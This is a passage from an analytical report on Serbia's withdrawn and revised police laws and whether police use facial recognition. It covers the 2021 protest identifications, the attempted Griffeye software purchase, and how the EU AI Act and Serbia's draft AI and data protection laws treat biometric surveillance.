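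That wording was meant to reassure critics, but it annoyed some of them. European Western Balkans complained that the government was treating the problem as one of vocabulary, as if people had just misread the text. Still, the announcement acknowledged public doubts and discussions with outside organisations, whereas in 2021 Vučić had denied any pressure. SHARE thanked its partners for "this victory" and again called for a moratorium. A former data protection commissioner joined that call, according to EDRi's *SERBIA* (2023).

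### Explaining the withdrawals

In an article for EDRi after the first withdrawal, SHARE called the new Law on Personal Data Protection a key precondition for that outcome, because the law required an impact assessment and so gave the Commissioner two occasions to refuse the project. SHARE also credited the citizens who had mapped cameras and signed the petition, support from European partners and MEPs, more than 300 news articles in Serbia and abroad over about two years, and a campaign that combined legal and technical arguments with examples from everyday life.

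The Commissioner's refusals had blocked facial recognition under the existing rules, and the government responded by drafting new ones. The refusals help explain why the police needed a law, but they did not oblige the government to withdraw the draft. They gave SHARE an independent authority to cite, and they meant that the government could not lawfully switch on the software if it abandoned the draft.

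There is better evidence that public criticism mattered. By SHARE's account, a week after Vučić had spoken of a formal reason, the Ministry opened the first meeting by saying that civil society's criticism had made consultations necessary. It then devoted most of the following meetings to biometric data. Stefan Vladisavljev of the Belgrade think tank Foundation BFPE, who was not part of SHARE's campaign team, told RFE/RL that NGOs had been "effective at moving the conversation on this issue and pressing the authorities". None of this shows how much weight Vučić or Brnabić gave to SHARE in particular. The media coverage mostly built up before either draft existed, and several other organisations were objecting at the same time.

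Vučić's explanation for 2021 is partly convincing. Elections took place on 3 April 2022, and the Ministry waited until eight months after them to publish the second draft, as he had suggested it would. But he had known the likely election dates for more than two weeks when the first draft was withdrawn on 23 September 2021. On 5 September, he said the vote would fall on 3 or 17 April, as Beta Briefing's *Vucic* (2021) reported. Criticism of the draft grew between those two dates. The approaching vote probably made that criticism harder to ignore, so the election and the campaign may well both have contributed to the withdrawal.

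The threat of protest is a more plausible explanation for the second withdrawal, in December 2022, than an upcoming election or a lack of votes. No national election was due, and although Vučić's party had lost its absolute majority in April, it still governed with its long-standing coalition partner, so the government could presumably have passed the law. The threat was also credible, because a year earlier the government had dropped a new expropriation law after demonstrators blocked roads around the country. But the People's Party had only announced its protests, and the government's statement did not mention them. The order of events is consistent with the government avoiding a confrontation during the New Year holidays, but does not prove that motive.

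European pressure is a weaker explanation for the withdrawals. Serbia is a candidate for EU membership, and a police law that clashed with European standards could have slowed its accession. But the known interventions came from small groups of MEPs. The European Parliament has to approve a new member state at the end of the process, while the European Commission and the member states conduct the negotiations, and there is no public sign that either demanded a withdrawal. Neither Vučić nor Brnabić cited the EU as a reason. The MEPs' support probably helped SHARE most within Serbia, by making it harder to dismiss the objections as those of a few activists in Belgrade.

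Elections cannot fully explain the withdrawals, since none was approaching when the government withdrew the second draft. Comparing the two rounds does not show which of the other pressures mattered, because civil society, the opposition and MEPs all objected to both drafts within a few weeks. It is also unclear how far facial recognition was responsible. Beta Briefing's *Government Withdraws Controversial Draft Law on Police* (2022) lists warrantless home searches and the minister's power over the police director alongside biometric surveillance among the experts' criticisms. If cameras had been the only problem, the Ministry could have removed the biometric articles and sent the rest to parliament. By withdrawing the whole text, the government avoided saying which objections it accepted.

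Some opponents thought it had accepted none of them. Tepić suspected a tactical retreat, though she expected the delay to help the law's opponents organise. Members of the opposition said the government would probably not give up the law, because the equipment had arrived and some people were already training to use it. The government did return with a revised text, which it showed to civil society in January 2023. In April 2026 the Ministry held a public debate on another Draft Law on Internal Affairs. Nine organisations criticised that draft in Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Joint Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs*.

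## Has the lack of a law kept facial recognition out of police use?

Nobody has shown that Serbian police have used facial recognition on the public. The Commissioner inspected the Ministry in January 2022, RFE/RL investigated later that year, and neither found any use. But the same wave of protests prompted both inquiries, and the police could use some recognition software without connecting it to a street camera.

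The government's account has hardly changed since 2019. According to Toskić Cvetinović, it answers every inquiry by saying that it installed the cameras, never acquired recognition software and uses the equipment as ordinary video surveillance. RFE/RL reported instead that the authorities had not activated the cameras' facial recognition feature. The police would have to buy missing software, but they could simply switch on an inactive feature. Marinović, the Commissioner, told RFE/RL only that it was his "understanding" that the police did not have the appropriate software yet.

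### The protests of 2021

In November and December 2021, hundreds of thousands of people protested against the mining company Rio Tinto's plans to extract lithium in Serbia. Environmental groups shared pictures of what looked like plainclothes police filming the crowds with an unfamiliar device. Protesters then received more than 1,000 fines for blocking roads and other traffic offences. Some of those fined by post said no officer had checked their identity at the protest. According to the notices, the police had identified them from video. This led people to suspect that the police had used facial recognition.

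The Commissioner's inspection established that the device was a Huawei EP 821, which combines a police radio, body camera and smartphone. The Ministry said the device could not recognise faces. It admitted owning similar devices but said it could not determine whether the people in the pictures worked for the Ministry. Charles Rollet of IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, agreed that the device had no recognition function but pointed out that the police could easily run its footage through facial recognition software elsewhere.

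Court records reviewed by RFE/RL suggest that police identified demonstrators by eye, which is more laborious than using software. Police testified that they had orders to film the demonstrators instead of dispersing them, and to identify them afterwards. In one case, officers watched footage on a screen at their station and pointed out people they knew. Others testified that they had quotas of people to identify, and some searched social media profiles for matching faces. Tara Petrović of Civic Initiatives, a legal organisation that analysed 254 of the cases, called this "a system of low-tech facial recognition".

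In some cases, however, the police could not say who had identified the protester, and the court concluded that the testifying officer had not. Facial recognition could explain this, but so could bad record-keeping, and the protesters' own lawyers accept that it does not prove the police used the software. The Commissioner's inspectors could not follow up on these cases because the Ministry answered their questions in January 2022, months before the problems emerged in court. His finding therefore seems to rest partly on the Ministry's own description of its equipment.

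Neither inquiry covers the student protests that began in November 2024. Protesters have since had other reasons to distrust the authorities. SHARE Foundation found, for example, that at least 14 people, including members of the student movement, had been targeted with advanced spyware since the start of 2026. Spyware infects phones, so this finding is not evidence of what the police do with camera footage.

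### Griffeye

The Ministry's best-documented attempt to obtain facial recognition software involved a Swedish company, Griffeye. In 2021 the Ministry sought to buy Griffeye Analyze DI Pro and meant to deploy it right away, according to Biometric Update's *Serbian data protection authority criticizes alleged facial recognition forensics plan*, which summarises an article by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN).

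Griffeye's program helps investigators sort collections of pictures and videos, for example from a seized computer, and find the same face in different files. Europol uses it, and American agencies use Griffeye's software to investigate child exploitation. The program also searches the internet for information about a person, according to Biometric Update.

Griffeye's program works after the event, on files an officer has chosen, and the company describes it as a system for "one user". It would therefore normally process far fewer faces than live recognition on a camera network. But it does not need such a network, so an officer could in principle load a protest video filmed on a phone. Experts told RFE/RL that it might also work with Huawei's hardware. The nearest equivalent in the 2022 package was the semi-automated search of stored biometric data.

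SHARE has written that the Ministry purchased the software, but the available evidence supports only an attempted purchase. BIRN's April 2022 article cited the Ministry's procurement requests without confirming a sale, and Biometric Update reported that the Ministry had not yet made a purchase. Marinović thought the Ministry was probably still trying. He told BIRN that "no police in the world would give up on such things" and that Serbian law did not permit such sophisticated processing of citizens' data.

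| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Police filmed the 2021 protests and identified people from the footage | Documented | Court records and police testimony |
| The people pictured with Huawei terminals were police | Alleged | Photographs and videos; the Ministry says it cannot confirm who they were |
| Police ran the 2021 footage through recognition software | Alleged, and denied by the Ministry | The Commissioner and RFE/RL found no use |
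| Police used recognition software at the student protests | Not established | Both inquiries came too early to cover them |
| The Ministry tried to buy Griffeye's program | Documented | Procurement requests cited by BIRN |
| The Ministry bought it | Alleged | SHARE's account; BIRN did not confirm a sale |

### Cameras outside the police

Public bodies kept buying cameras after the government withdrew the second draft. In early 2024 BIRN mapped many institutions that owned surveillance cameras and facial recognition software, according to Biometric Update's *Serbia’s surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*. Radio Free Europe found that 42 local governments had bought cameras, some of them capable of facial recognition. Camera networks now extend to schools, parks and public companies.

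BIRN's total of 8,000 cameras is close to the Ministry's figure from 2020, so the number of owners is a better measure of growth. When the government says it has no recognition software, it is talking about the police system in Belgrade. The newer cameras come mostly from the Chinese manufacturers Dahua and Hikvision, often through intermediaries. Buyers usually get the hardware and software together, so a town could own a recognition function without having ordered it separately. BIRN's map shows only ownership, so it does not show whether the function is used.

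### A third police draft

In January 2023, Prime Minister Brnabić brought civil society organisations and the relevant ministries together to discuss the provisions the organisations had criticised. From then until April, the Ministry held several meetings with a working group of the National Convention on the European Union, a body through which Serbian organisations follow the accession talks. According to joint comments published by the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, the Ministry set up a new working group in November 2024, made up only of its own representatives, and gave it until the end of January 2025 to write a third draft. In August 2025 the Ministry invited the Convention to consultations. The Convention declined because it saw no point in discussing a new police law while the police were violating the existing one every day.

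In the third draft, published in April 2026, the Ministry seems to have given up on writing facial recognition into police law. In *Коментар на Нацрт закона о обради података о личности* (2026), a commentary on the companion draft about data processing, the think tank Belgrade Centre for Security Policy praised the Ministry for removing the most disputed provisions on biometric surveillance. Article 57 of the main draft, quoted in the centre's *Komentar BCBP na Nacrt zakona o unutrasnjim poslovima 2026* (2026), lets the police film and photograph people in public places, read licence plates and detect minor offences. It does not mention facial recognition, so it would be a very weak basis for using it under the data protection law.

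The draft would still give the police plenty of footage to search with facial recognition if another law allowed it. Article 57 requires them to keep recordings for at least 30 days and sets no maximum. It also lets them use the camera systems of public authorities, organisations and companies, which presumably include those of the 42 local governments. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy asked the Ministry to make 30 days the upper limit and to restrict the use of other bodies' cameras to police tasks.

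The public debate on the draft, which has almost 300 articles, ran from 3 to 24 April and included only 14 working days because of Orthodox Easter. Serbia had promised the European Union a new police law under its Reform Agenda, a list of reforms tied to EU funding, and faced a final deadline of June 2026. The Ministry published its report on the debate on 12 May but did not publish the revised draft. Parliament passed 32 agenda items on 25 June, according to *Skupština Srbije izglasala izmene „Mrdićevih zakona“ i ostale tačke dnevnog reda* (Lukac, 2026). It passed another 18 on 10 July, including a weapons law that the Ministry had put out for debate alongside the police draft, according to B92's *Završeno Osmo vanredno zasedanje Skupštine Srbije; Usvojeno svih 18 tačaka*. It is unclear whether parliament has adopted the police law.

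### What the EU's AI Act allows

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, does not bind Serbia, but candidate countries have to bring their laws into line with EU law before they join. Since February 2025 the act has banned police from using real-time facial recognition in public spaces, except where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to find particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
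- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Armed robbery is on the list and ordinary theft is not.

Even then, the police may look only for specifically targeted people. The member state must have passed its own law permitting the practice, and the police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. A court or an independent authority has to approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

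The EU's AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public spaces unless an exception applies, but the ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. The act classes those searches as high-risk, forbids untargeted ones and generally requires police to seek approval within 48 hours. It does not apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. BIRN warned in a report that the act does not prohibit remote biometric identification in public spaces, which is right for recorded footage but too strong for live recognition by police.

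SHARE had tried to get a stricter law. On 18 April 2023, it and Politiscope, an organisation in Zagreb, wrote to members of the two European Parliament committees handling the bill (SHARE Foundation and Politiscope 2023). They welcomed the planned ban on real-time identification and asked the committees to extend it to searches of recorded footage, making it a general ban on biometric surveillance. They described their region as "notorious for weak institutions", cited Belgrade's Huawei cameras, and warned that without a general ban Chinese companies would go on selling cheap surveillance technology there. Parliament adopted a position close to their request that June, but the member states secured the exceptions in the final negotiations.

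### Two more laws in preparation

Serbia's planned AI law borrows heavily from the EU's AI Act. NALED's *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji*, a summary by an association of Serbian companies and municipalities, lists real-time biometric identification in public places among the prohibited systems. But the working version of the law permits it in exceptional cases, with a court order and limits on time and place. In urgent cases the police could start without an order but would have to seek approval within 24 hours. Facial recognition is also listed among the high-risk systems, and public authorities would have to assess the effect of these systems on human rights before using them.

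If parliament adopts this exception, the police could argue that it gives them a legal basis for live recognition, even though the new police draft does not mention the technology. That argument would depend on whether the final text specifies the aims and the data precisely enough. The working version also exempts AI systems for "military and security purposes". NALED gives the Ministry of Defence as an example, but if the exemption also covered police work, the court-order requirement might not apply to the police.

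The second text is a new Law on Personal Data Protection, which the Ministry of Justice published on 30 July 2026 and opened for consultation until 10 September. According to Mijatovic's *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law*, the law would grow from 102 to 175 articles and cover law enforcement in a separate part. It would add rules on biometric identification and video surveillance, including a six-month limit on keeping footage. High-risk AI systems would require an impact assessment and the Commissioner's opinion, similar to the requirement that stopped the Interior Ministry in 2019 and 2020. The rules on biometric identification could either restrict the police or give them the authority they lack, depending on how parliament words them.

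Partners Serbia criticised both texts. In the weekly Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri*, Toskić Cvetinović said the working version of the AI law looks almost copied from the EU act but omits some of its most important guarantees. She objected mainly to the defence exemption, because the EU leaves defence to member states that have their own rules, whereas Serbia would leave the sector unregulated. She also objected that the government would appoint the new AI agency's director and approve its budget. She said the data protection draft would limit people's rights when someone processes their data for AI. She suspected a coordinated intention to lower protection.

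On 6 October 2026, Vreme reported that the AI law still had no official draft. The government needs to adopt it by the end of the year to receive money from the EU's Growth Plan for the Western Balkans, and elections are approaching. The data protection draft had completed its public debate but was not yet law. In RTS's *Одлазећи повереник упозорава*, the outgoing Commissioner called for a new law and better protection of personal data.

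### Would Serbia be breaking with EU practice?

It has become harder to argue, as opponents of the withdrawn drafts often did, that Serbia is moving away from Europe. McConvey (2026) reported on 1 October in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that Italy had deployed the technology, amid a flurry of activity elsewhere in Europe. Serbia's government can now point to an EU member that uses live recognition and an EU law that allows it under certain conditions.

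Neither would have justified the 2022 package, which allowed searches for any offence prosecuted ex officio and real-time searches of a chosen location. The EU act permits real-time searches only for specifically targeted people. The package would still have been inconsistent with EU law, but critics would have had to base their argument on the act's conditions rather than on a supposed total ban.

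The working version of the AI law is much closer to the EU's rules, so comparing the two gives opponents little argument against the working version's exception for live recognition. SHARE opposes the technology whatever other countries do, and it doubts that Serbian institutions would enforce any limits. The EU's safeguards depend on police asking for permission and on an independent court or authority being willing to refuse them. If SHARE's Milošević is right that officers have searched phone records without authorisation, adding a court-order requirement to the AI law would not be enough. Someone outside the police would also need to check how they use the system.
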